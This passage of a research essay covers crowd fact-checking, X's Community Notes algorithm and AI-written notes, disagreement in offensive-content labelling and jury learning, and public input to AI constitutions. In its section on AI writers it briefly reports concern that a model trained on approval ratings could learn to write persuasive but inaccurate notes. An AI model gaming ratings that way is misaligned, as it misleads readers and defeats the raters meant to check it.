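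In *Moderating with the Mob*, Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) came to a less favourable conclusion, that ordinary users cannot identify false news in real time as well as professionals can. Their raters judged popular articles within three days of publication. According to Resnick and colleagues, the majority verdict of 25 people matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict for 62% of 135 articles, while a single fact-checker matched it for 69%. With so few articles, a gap of seven percentage points could easily be due to chance. But the timing may matter a great deal. Allen and colleagues' articles were weeks or months old, so other people may already have exposed the false ones. On social media, corrections are most useful in the first few hours.

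### How many lay raters equal one journalist

Resnick and colleagues reused most of the articles from both studies and measured how many lay raters it takes to replace a journalist. Facebook funded the work. Four experienced journalists researched about 370 articles and rated how misleading each one was, from 1 to 7. Crowdworkers rated the same articles under three conditions. Some only read the article, some also had to search for evidence, and some reviewed links that the searchers had found. In each condition, every article received 54 ratings, 18 each from liberals, moderates and conservatives.

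To calculate how many lay raters equal one journalist, the researchers set one journalist's ratings aside as the target. They averaged a few randomly drawn lay ratings for each article, then correlated these averages with the target across all the articles. They repeated this with many random draws, with each journalist as the target, and with lay groups of every size from one to 54, which produced a curve of how well a group of each size predicts a journalist. They tested journalists in the same way. One journalist's ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with another's, the average of two reached 0.70, and the average of three reached 0.73. The number of lay raters "equal to" one journalist is the group size at which the lay curve reaches 0.65.

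| Lay raters needed to equal | Read only | Searched for evidence | Reviewed others' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| One journalist | 7.69 | 3.40 | 3.80 |
| Two journalists | more than 54 | 7.08 | 13.55 |
| Three journalists | more than 54 | 15.22 | more than 54 |

A figure of 7.69 means using eight raters for 69% of articles and seven for the rest. For Allen and colleagues' articles alone, it took 7.85 raters without research to equal one journalist, or 3.80 with a search, and again 54 raters without research could not equal two journalists. The estimates are rough, with a 95% range of about 4 to 25 for the 7.69 figure and a much narrower range of 2.5 to 4.6 with a search.

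It may seem odd that eight people can replace one journalist while 54 cannot replace two. The reason is that averaging cannot remove errors that the raters share. If one lay rater's ratings have a correlation of r with a journalist's, and two lay raters' have a correlation of ρ with each other, the average of k raters has a correlation with the journalist of about

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

As k grows, this levels off at r / √ρ. Without research, r was 0.46 and ρ was about 0.42, so the limit is about 0.71, barely above the score of two journalists and below the score of three. Searching for evidence raised the limit to about 0.77.

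Reviewing other people's links made raters agree with one another more but raised the ceiling only to about 0.73. Resnick and colleagues suspect that raters who saw the same links made the same mistakes. This lack of independence weakens Condorcet's theorem. Some of the benefit of searching may also arise because the searchers were more diligent to begin with. Only 28% of the people assigned to search qualified for the task, compared with 41% of those who only had to read.

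The method measures agreement with journalists, not accuracy itself. Among people who only read the articles, fewer than four liberals together agreed with the journalists as well as one journalist did, but even 18 conservatives did not. When people also searched for information, matching one journalist took about two liberals or five or six conservatives. The conservatives may have judged the articles less accurately, or the journalists may have shared some of the liberals' biases. Resnick and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their data. A platform that wants conservatives to accept its fact-checks therefore needs more evidence than its crowd's agreement with journalists.

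### How X's algorithm looks for agreement

Community Notes began as a pilot in January 2021. Any contributor can propose a note, and other contributors rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". A bridging algorithm, which rewards approval from people who usually disagree with each other, then determines whether X shows the note under the post.

The software first turns the ratings into numbers: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. It then tries to predict each rating with a formula that Li, De and colleagues (2025) give in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a paper written partly by X staff:

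predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous a particular rater is. f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint, and this is its helpfulness score.

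The software finds the values that best fit millions of ratings, so people who rate notes alike end up close together. In practice, the scale corresponds roughly to left and right, although nobody tells the software who is on which side. The fitting process penalises values far from zero. Andreou and Sirivianos rebuilt the model from public data in *Two Fault Lines* (2026), using X's penalties, which are five times as heavy for i_n, the value for the note itself, as for the viewpoint numbers. The model therefore explains ratings by viewpoint where it can and attributes only the remainder to the note.

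As a simplified example, suppose μ is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, left-leaning raters are at −1, right-leaning raters are at +1, and there are no penalties.

| | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Note's viewpoint (f_n) | Helpfulness score (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | Helpful (1) | Not helpful (0) | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note B | Helpful (1) | Helpful (1) | 0 | 0.5 |

For note A, the formula predicts ratings of 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 from the left and 0.5 + 0 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 from the right. Viewpoint completely explains these ratings, so the note's helpfulness score is zero. The score would still be zero if eight of its ten raters leaned left, even though 80% of them would find the note helpful and it would easily win a majority vote. Viewpoint cannot explain why both sides like note B, so the formula attributes those ratings to the note itself.

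X shows a note if its helpfulness score is high enough and it passes other checks, such as a limit on how far its viewpoint lies from the centre. In practice, a note also needs about ten ratings, and most notes never get a verdict.

Agreement between left and right is harder to reach on some subjects than others. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 27% of notes about scams, 9% of those about COVID-19 and vaccines, and 7% of those about immigration. They also found a second division among raters, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. This division is largely separate from politics, and X's single scale doesn't measure it. Among notes with at least 100 ratings and little left-right division, X published 72% of those that divided raters least in this second way, but only 12% of those that divided them most. Some of the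 unpublished notes may deserve their low scores. But X may never publish a vaccine note if people who trust health agencies support it and people who don't reject it, regardless of party.

### Do raters prefer notes by AI?

X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025, and anyone can apply to run one. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the programme for X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that a new AI writer first submits test notes. Software checks these for working links, abuse and opinionated wording, but not for truth. The number of notes the AI writer may then submit depends on its ratings. An AI writer whose notes succeed 10% of the time, after subtracting those rated unhelpful, can submit 50 a day, and one that succeeds 20% of the time can submit 500.

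Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months from November 2025. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence about posts that users had reported as misleading. GPT-5-mini then decided whether each post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. It wrote no note for about a third of the posts, usually because they did not seem misleading. The system published 1,614 notes, all labelled as AI-written, and the researchers compared them with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same set of posts. 42,521 volunteers gave these notes 108,169 ratings.

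With ratings converted to a 0–100 scale, politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about ten points higher than the human ones. Left-leaning raters favoured the AI notes by a similar margin, but right-leaning raters favoured them by only about one point. These group averages support Li and Bakker's description of the AI notes as having broad appeal across the political spectrum, but their main statistical model implies that the advantage disappears among strongly right-leaning raters and that those furthest to the right prefer the human notes.

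X showed only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human notes, even though the AI notes had better ratings. Li and Bakker attribute the gap to timing. X gives AI writers a post only after enough users have reported it, while people can write a note as soon as they see the post. On posts with both kinds of note, people had written 66% of their notes before the AI note appeared. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and the typical human note had 51 ratings, while the typical AI note had 22. The algorithm's penalties pull the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, so a late note can get a lower score than an equally good early one.

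To test this explanation, the researchers recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then had a slightly higher average helpfulness score than the human notes, 0.21 against 0.18. More AI notes would also have qualified to be shown, but that difference was small enough to be chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note won 54% of the rest. The timing explanation is therefore plausible, but the AI notes' advantage looks modest.

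### Half of visible notes

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a report from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, appears to contradict these results. It covers all notes from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 by AI writers, and finds that X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones.

Most of the contradiction probably comes from the choice of posts. R Street compared notes on different posts. People can write about anything, including obscure posts that attract few raters, while AI writers work on posts that other users have already reported. On the posts in Li and Bakker's study, X showed 18.0% of the human notes, about twice the rate for human notes in general. People seem to do as well as AI writers when they write about the same kind of post. In R Street's figures, AI writers produced one visible note for every 304 volunteer ratings, compared with one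 for every 908 for human writers, but some of that efficiency also comes from the choice of posts.

The share of visible notes written by AI has grown quickly. It was 13.9% over the seven months R Street studied. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to the news site Indicator, which described the people behind the accounts as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. In June, a single AI writer run by X produced 52% of visible notes, Miller and colleagues report. Of the posts that had a visible note that month, 42% had only AI notes, and AI writers had proposed no note on 30%.

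So far, AI notes have mostly added to human notes rather than replaced them. The number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived, and R Street found that people kept writing about as many notes as before. When Indicator raised the concentration of writing in a few accounts, X's Keith Coleman answered that the growing number of AI notes on the site shows that people clearly value them. That is a fair point about popularity, but if one writer produces half of the visible notes, a consistent error in how it searches or reasons could reach far more readers than one volunteer's mistake, and raters would have to catch it.

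### Does "helpful to both sides" mean true?

The bridging formula has no term for whether a note is true. It corrects for partisan bias by discounting false beliefs that only one side holds, which it treats as differences of viewpoint. But when both sides share a false belief, everyone's ratings rise and the algorithm credits the increase to the note. For example, if a note on a post about pancreatic cancer recommended a low-fat diet, raters on the left and right might well both find it helpful.

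The scoring can also hide accurate notes, because a note's score stays low if one party's supporters reject it, as note A's does. The absence of a note is therefore weak evidence that a post is accurate or that a proposed note was wrong. Anyone using Community Notes as ground truth should treat notes without a verdict as unlabelled, not as failures.

Raters' explanations suggest that they prefer AI notes for reasons other than accuracy. In Li and Bakker's study, raters were more likely to credit AI notes with good sources (58%, against 51% for human notes) and less likely to call them argumentative or biased (15% against 22%). AI notes cited Reuters far more often than human notes did, and posts on X far less often. But among raters who had reservations, 24% marked AI notes as "incorrect" and 23% marked human notes that way. Good sources are some evidence of accuracy, but only if they support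 the note's claims.

The most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary. R Street describes one that correctly identified the origin of a character in a meme but missed that the post was a joke. Volunteers can judge whether a note is needed at least as well as a professional fact-checker can, because that depends on how readers would understand the post.

Outside experts have rarely checked the notes' accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, in which Matthew Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. This is encouraging, especially on such a divisive subject, but the study covers one topic and came out more than a year before AI systems began writing notes. Neither Li and Bakker nor Miller and colleagues had experts check whether the AI notes were true.

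Even if 97% of visible notes are accurate, that figure does not measure how well the raters reject false ones. If X shows 100 notes and three are wrong, the raters may have screened out 297 of 300 wrong notes, or only three of six. To measure the false positive rate, fact-checkers would have to assess a random sample of proposed notes, including those X never showed, without knowing who wrote them or what scores the notes received.

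Such a test becomes more necessary as developers train AI writers on the ratings. Li and colleagues warned in 2025 that a model optimised for helpfulness scores might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes. X's AI writer now uses a version of Grok trained on what volunteers previously found helpful. A second model predicts whether a draft will win approval, and a third deletes published notes that are doing poorly, sometimes after only three ratings. Training the writer on volunteers' ratings resembles the training in Wen and colleagues' experiment, which made wrong answers more convincing.

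Some differences should help. A note must persuade people with opposing views, and raters can click through to its sources and have no three-minute limit. X's system also compares images in a post with those in the cited sources, and can decline to write a note when it finds too little evidence. Approval ratings cannot show whether these safeguards are enough. Li and colleagues suggest helping raters by having one AI system attack a note and another defend it, as in the debate experiments.

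Since February 2026, X has also had an AI system draft some notes and revise them in response to volunteers' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 211,850 pieces of feedback on these drafts. The system was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and rarely adopted opinions about whether a post deserved a note. Revised notes scored higher, especially when someone had challenged the draft's main claim. This suggests that some raters check the substance, although improvement was again measured by the helpfulness score. X still showed these notes less often than notes by people or AI alone, largely because too few volunteers took part.

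### What professional fact-checkers object to

For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers from organisations working in 41 countries. One called Community Notes "a good idea that has been badly implemented", and many of the others broadly agreed. They liked its reach and plain language, and some used it to spot claims that were starting to spread. They objected to its speed, its anonymity and its weakness on difficult or divisive subjects. The interviews took place between May and September 2025, so their comments about AI writers were mostly predictions. They expected invented sources, confident errors and a poor grasp of local politics and culture.

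Fact-checkers have a stake in the answer because Meta, citing bias, ended its partnerships with them in the United States in 2025 and turned to a system like X's. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) note in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* that fact-checkers reject the charge of bias and point to regular internal and external reviews of their impartiality. Their objections should still be considered on their merits.

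X can argue that AI writers have sped up the process, since its own writer is first 60% of the time when it and someone else both propose a note on a post. But R Street found that both AI and human notes typically waited about six hours for a verdict, and AI cannot shorten that wait as long as only people may rate notes. The delay matters because notes seem to work once they appear. Miller and colleagues cite a finding that reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note.

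Fact-checkers complain that nobody knows who wrote or rated a note, or what standards they used, whereas members of the International Fact-Checking Network must disclose their sources and methods and correct their mistakes openly. X's defenders can answer that the ratings and the algorithm are public, which let outsiders rebuild the model and find its second division. Anyone can check how the system reached a verdict, though not whether a particular rater knew anything about the subject. Professional standards have not secured public trust either. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which half of Americans, and 70% of Republicans, thought fact-checkers were biased.

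The objection about difficult subjects is harder to answer, because the low publication rates on immigration and vaccines result from the requirement that opponents agree. Relaxing that requirement would produce more notes on these subjects but remove the main reason for each side to accept them. AI writers may ease the problem a little by using more neutral language. R Street found that X showed 15.8% of AI notes on politics, compared with 5.7% of human ones, although the choice of posts may explain some of that gap too.

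Coverage is also uneven between countries. A fact-checker in Southeast Asia told Bozkurt and colleagues that notes rarely appeared there. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of notes overall, and that the gap disappeared once they accounted for how few ratings Greek notes received. AI-written notes in Greek would still need Greek-speaking raters.

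Most of the fact-checkers wanted to work alongside volunteers instead of replacing them. They proposed that volunteers and AI handle simple cases, such as an old photograph presented as new, while professionals investigate complex or dangerous claims. This division makes sense because Allen and colleagues' crowds did best on articles that fact-checkers also found clear. Keeping professionals involved also makes sense because the notes already depend heavily on their work. AI writers regularly cite news agencies and fact-checking sites, and will have less to cite if those organisations lose their funding.

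Tech Policy Press' *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation* goes further and proposes a "fast lane" in which X would show certified fact-checkers' notes without waiting for a vote. That would help most with urgent medical claims, where a six-hour delay can do harm and lay raters may believe the false claim themselves. It would also bring back the arrangement that many conservatives distrusted. As a compromise, X could show such a note at once, name the organisation behind it, and let volunteers rate it afterwards. Readers could then see the professional verdict and whether people on both sides accept it.

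## Offensive content: choosing whose labels count

X can choose not to show a note when left and right disagree about it, but a platform that has to keep or delete an insulting comment must side with someone. So must a developer who trains a chatbot to avoid offensive replies. The usual method is to have three to five people label each item and keep the majority's answer. This treats the outvoted raters as mistaken, which is reasonable for random errors but not when the same people are outvoted for the same reason every time.

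### How a majority vote erases a minority

Suppose a coded insult targets a group that makes up a quarter of a platform's raters. They all recognise it and call every comment that contains it offensive, while the other raters notice nothing wrong. If three randomly chosen raters judge each comment, "offensive" wins only when at least two of them belong to the targeted group. The probability of this is

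3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ ≈ 0.16.

The other 84% of these comments are labeled harmless, and a model trained on the labels will mostly learn that the insult is acceptable. With 11 raters per comment, "offensive" would win only about 3% of the time, so adding raters makes the minority's judgment even less likely to prevail. The votes would look the same if the group had mistaken an innocent phrase for an insult, so the count alone cannot show which side is right.

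Split votes are common in real data. In the HateXplain dataset, three crowdworkers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found that the raters disagreed on 48.7% of the posts used for training. The test set had 950 split posts, and on 405 of them (42.6%) raters disagreed only over whether the post was hate speech or offensive. The paper emphasises this boundary, but the other 57% matter at least as much, because one rater labelled the post normal while another labelled it offensive or hate speech.

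When raters split between "hateful" and "offensive", they apparently noticed the same words but disagreed about whether those words made the post hateful or only offensive. Raters had also highlighted the words that justified their label. On a scale where 1 means identical, two raters' highlights overlapped by 0.59 on average when they chose different labels and by 0.57 when they chose the same one, so carelessness does not seem to explain most of the splits. However, the dataset has only three raters per post and no information about their backgrounds, so it cannot show whether the outvoted raters shared any values. They may just have been stricter or more lenient than the other two on that post.

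Muhumuza and colleagues also tested whether models do better if they learn from the split votes. They trained one model on majority labels, a second on the proportions of votes, and a third to make separate predictions for 106 raters and average them. The first two were right on about 80% of unanimous posts and 58% of split ones. The third was right on 83% of unanimous posts and 55% of split ones. The researchers conclude that developers need to change the labelling itself, for example by replacing the categories with a scale of harm from 1 to 5.

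The test was biased against the alternatives, though, because it still counted the majority label as correct. A model that perfectly predicted the outvoted rater would have failed. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a common problem in research that tries to preserve disagreement. The third model's one advantage was that it was less confident in its mistakes at the boundary (0.50 on average, against 0.71 for the first). A platform could use that uncertainty to pass such posts to a person.

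### Who disagrees about chatbot safety

To find out whether outvoted raters have something in common, researchers need many ratings of each item and information about the raters. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides both for conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. One part of the dataset has 990 conversations and 173 raters from the United States and India, with 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. The other has 350 conversations and 123 American raters, who each rated every conversation. They answered 16 questions about each chatbot reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. A single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". The researchers later removed 13 raters from the first pool and 19 from the second for poor-quality work.

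In one conversation reported in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 104 remaining raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. Most of the full pool agreed with most of the Black raters, but a typical dataset would have had only a few ratings of it. A majority of three randomly chosen Black raters would call it unsafe about 79% of the time, but a majority of three randomly chosen white raters would do so only about 29% of the time.

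Few such gaps hold up across all the conversations. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the 350 conversations. For each group, they divided the members' agreement with each other by their agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that the group shares a distinct view. To test whether a ratio could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffled the raters' demographic details and recalculated it. Age and gender made no significant difference on their own. Among racial groups, only Latine raters stood out, with a ratio of 1.14. The table gives the combinations of race and gender that differed significantly from chance.

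| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with other raters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Only the white men's ratio remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The white men agreed with one another largely because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". But there were only nine of them, and even their agreement was low on a scale where 1 is perfect. White women and Asian women agreed more with outsiders than with one another, so it would be a mistake to treat either group as having a shared view.

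Homan and colleagues, who analysed both parts of the dataset, also found that race and gender had weak effects separately but stronger effects in some combinations. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. The researchers also report a strong effect of age but contradict themselves about its direction. The differences also depend on the material. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), which used a different set of comments, Black raters and people over 60 gave higher offensiveness scores, and men and women did not differ significantly.

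Even real differences between groups poorly predict how individuals label content. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that any one demographic characteristic accounted for at most 1.7% of the variation in labels for the same item in DICES, and at most 2.6% and 6.2% in two other datasets. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

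Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another, equally large, find a comment offensive. Guessing "offensive" for everyone would be right 55% of the time, and knowing each person's group cannot improve on that. Yet a survey of a thousand people from each group would clearly reveal the gap. Averaging over n people reduces the variance due to individual quirks from σ² to σ²/n but leaves the difference between the groups unchanged. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that demographic information barely helped models predict one person's label but did help them predict the average for a group or the whole population.

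### What safety experts add

A trust and safety expert also labelled each of the 350 DICES conversations, and a pool of five experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority verdict in 34% of conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30%, while the reverse happened in only 4%. The gap is striking because one "yes" out of 16 was enough to score a conversation "unsafe".

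The experts may have noticed dangers that the crowd missed. Specialists could well be better at answering the largely factual questions, such as whether a reply contains a demonstrably false theory. But these experts also write the guidelines for Google's raters, so their labels are good evidence of whether a reply breaks the company's rules. The labels cannot show that the rules are right, or that a joke about lynching is harmless to the people it frightens.

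The overall disagreement rate combines cases where the crowd missed a danger with cases where the crowd and the experts applied different standards. Researchers could test which explains a disagreement by showing the crowd the experts' written reasons, which are in the dataset, and asking for a second verdict, as with the clichés in AI fiction. The single agreed label also hides how much the experts disagreed with each other. They may have disagreed a lot, as the psychiatrists who rated answers about suicide did.

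Fleisig and colleagues argue that expertise should include lived experience. Someone who is often targeted with a coded insult may know more about its use than a professional moderator does. The argument is most convincing when the knowledge is this specific. But members of the targeted group may not all have that knowledge or want the same comments removed.

### How jury learning works

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed that platforms should choose openly whose judgments their software follows. They used 107,620 social media comments, each scored by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 raters had also given details such as their gender, race and politics. The system works as follows:

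1. A model learns to predict the score that each rater would give a new comment. It combines a language model, which processes the text, with the kind of software that recommends films, which infers a person's tastes from their past ratings and those of similar people.
2. The operator, such as a forum's moderator, describes who should fill each of 12 seats on a jury. Four seats might go to Black women, for example.
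3. The software randomly selects raters who fit the descriptions, predicts their scores and averages them. It does this 100 times, with a new selection each time.
4. The median of the 100 averages is the verdict, and a score of 1 or more counts as toxic.

The operator can also see how many of the 100 juries would have decided differently, and the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. Suppose six jurors would score a comment 2 and the other six would score it 0. The average is 1, so the comment counts as toxic. Replacing a juror who scored it 2 with one who would score it 0 lowers the average to 0.83, and the comment stays up. The jury's makeup can also vary by topic, with more seats for women when a comment is about women's rights.

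On comments the model had not seen in training, its predictions differed from individual raters' scores by 0.61 points on average. A standard classifier, which predicts one score for everyone, was off by 0.90. A version that used the raters' groups but not their individual histories was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modeling raters individually. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), which used ratings from the same source, also found that group details did not significantly improve a model that already accounted for individual raters.

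Among the racial groups that Gordon and colleagues report, the average prediction error fell most for Black raters, from 1.12 to 0.65. An error of 0.65 is still considerable when one point separates "not toxic" from "slightly toxic". A group's average rating is easier to predict. For 550 comments that ten people had rated, the predicted average was off by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

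### What moderators did with it

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators, mostly from the chat platform Discord, to design a jury for a social media site. They call this a field evaluation, although the site was imaginary and the moderators took part through an online survey. In the 16 usable juries, non-white people's share of the seats was 2.9 times their share of the original raters, and non-binary people's was 31.5 times. Most of the moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and many gave extra seats to groups that the sample comments targeted.

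On average, these juries changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. The changed decisions tended to concern divisive comments, on which the original raters disagreed 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest.

The 13.6% probably includes decisions that would have changed even with a jury that mirrored the original raters, because jury learning predicts raters' scores more accurately than the standard classifier. Comparing the moderators' juries with such a jury would isolate the effect of the juries' composition. The figure also does not show whether the new decisions were better, which for contested comments depends on whose standard one accepts.

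### The case for keeping every label

Jury learning is one application of perspectivism, the view that datasets should preserve the whole distribution of labels instead of reducing it to one answer. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) argues against relying on majority votes. A developer who keeps every label can still calculate the majority later, but nobody can recover the individual votes from a majority label.

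Fleisig and colleagues add that developers often confuse two meanings of "bias". A rater whose scores are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but may not be prejudiced. If most raters fail to recognise an insult, the average itself may reflect prejudice. They also note that people judge differently when they know what a label is for. In one experiment, raters were less likely to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say it had the features the code prohibited, presumably because breaking a rule has consequences. Some disagreement about offensive comments may therefore come from different guesses about whether a "yes" will lead to a warning, a deletion or a ban.

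Perspectivism is less suitable where raters can be wrong. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026), a study of personalised moderation, treats each label as a valid perspective. That is defensible for offence, but a rater who votes for the low-fat diet for pancreatic cancer is mistaken. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) more usefully separates disagreement that a better-designed task could resolve from disagreement that would remain. The DICES verdicts mix the two, because raters can mark a reply "unsafe" for being false, insulting or both.

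### Careless raters and dissenters

Keeping every label also means keeping the labels of people who clicked at random. Checking for raters who often disagree with the rest can help find them, but it also catches sincere dissenters. Homan and colleagues flagged raters who disagreed unusually often, gave the same answer repeatedly, or took an unusually short or long time, and inspected their answers by hand before removing anyone.

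Such filtering can change whose views the data represent. According to Aroyo and colleagues' counts for the 350 conversations, the researchers removed 14 of 61 men but only five of 62 women, and six of 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine raters. All 19 removed raters may have been careless, but the demographic counts don't show whether they were. Fleisig and colleagues suggest testing raters on items about which no reasonable person would disagree. Asking raters to rate some difficult items twice would also help identify sincere dissenters.

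Dissenters are also the hardest people to simulate. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and found larger errors for raters who disagreed more with others. Having more labels from a rater made no significant difference. The algorithms did not include jury learning, but some used similar recommendation methods. Part of the effect may come from careless raters, whose answers nobody could predict. If the effect also applies to sincere dissenters, jury learning will be least accurate for the people it is supposed to include. Resampling the jury 100 times would not help if the model's predictions are wrong for most members of a group.

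### What a simulated jury lacks

Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their juries do not deliberate, so a simulated juror hears no arguments and cannot learn from the others. In Samuel Sommers's mock trials, white jurors made fewer factual mistakes when they sat on a racially mixed jury. Adding simulated Black jurors changes the average score but has no such effect on the predictions for white jurors. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes an alternative for hate speech, in which researchers discuss disagreements with the raters instead of settling them by majority vote. This reveals why people differ, but it would be far too slow to use for every comment on a large platform.

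The raters also never agreed to serve. Most had scored about 20 comments, and a platform could use those scores to simulate their votes on millions more. They cannot resign, explain themselves or object to a prediction. The system works best with personal details such as sexual orientation, which an attacker might be able to recover. Using real people from the targeted groups would avoid the simulation but expose them to a stream of abuse about themselves. Muhumuza and colleagues say such work should at least be voluntary and properly paid, with content warnings and mental health support.

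Someone still has to choose the jury, and in jury learning one operator can fill all 12 seats. In an American court, the two sides can challenge each other's choices. Gordon and colleagues admit that an operator who picks racist jurors will get a racist model, and that a platform could blame the jury for decisions it wanted anyway. Juries of real platform members can make moderation seem more legitimate, but predictions of what strangers would say may not have the same effect. The researchers recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting the public try out alternatives. Users could then see whose judgments the platform follows and argue for a different jury, although the platform would still decide whether to adopt it.

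## Rules for AI behaviour: citizen panels and legitimacy

A platform that adopts jury learning still has to decide who picks the jury, and AI companies similarly have to decide who sets the rules their chatbots follow. Staff at one company can decide how a model should handle political arguments, sexual content or a cancer patient's question about diet, and those rules apply to everyone who uses it. Disputes over these rules are about norms, so knowledge alone does not entitle anyone to settle them. Some companies have therefore turned to citizen panels, which consider rules instead of individual outputs.

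### Two senses of legitimacy

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. A decision-maker is descriptively legitimate if people accept its authority. Researchers call this perceived legitimacy and measure it with surveys. A decision-maker is normatively legitimate if people have good reason to accept its authority, for example because they elected it or because it respects their rights. A decision-maker can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. Users may accept a company's rules because they have never wondered who wrote them, and the losers of a fair vote may reject the result.

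A citizen panel can draw legitimacy from random selection, deliberation and published reasons. Random selection gives everyone the same chance of serving, so the sponsor cannot fill the seats with allies and campaigners cannot fill them by volunteering. Deliberation makes members hear objections before they settle on a view. Published reasons let people on the losing side check whether the panel considered their argument. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that authorities seem more legitimate when they explain their decisions, and that procedures feel fairer to people who can express a view, whatever the outcome.

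### Anthropic's public constitution

Constitutional AI is a training method from Anthropic. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. A model then picks whichever of two answers better fits a principle, and its choices replace some of the human ratings in RLHF. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, let members of the public supply the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

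The participants were 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The survey company's tools could not balance the sample by race. The researchers excluded people who had no familiarity with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. They did not talk to one another, so the process was closer to a vote than a deliberation. They submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they considered irrelevant.

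The software sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. It then scored each statement by multiplying the levels of support in the two groups:

score = P(agree, group 1) × P(agree, group 2).

Like the bridging algorithm on X, this penalises statements that only one side likes. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one support a rule. About 83% of all participants are in favour, but the rule scores only 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The researchers accepted statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cutoff at 0.723, which a rule reaches if about 85% of each group supports it.

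*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this, but it protects a minority only if the software identifies that minority as a separate group. If a tenth of each group opposes a rule, perhaps because it would hurt people with a particular disability, the rule scores 0.81 and passes easily.

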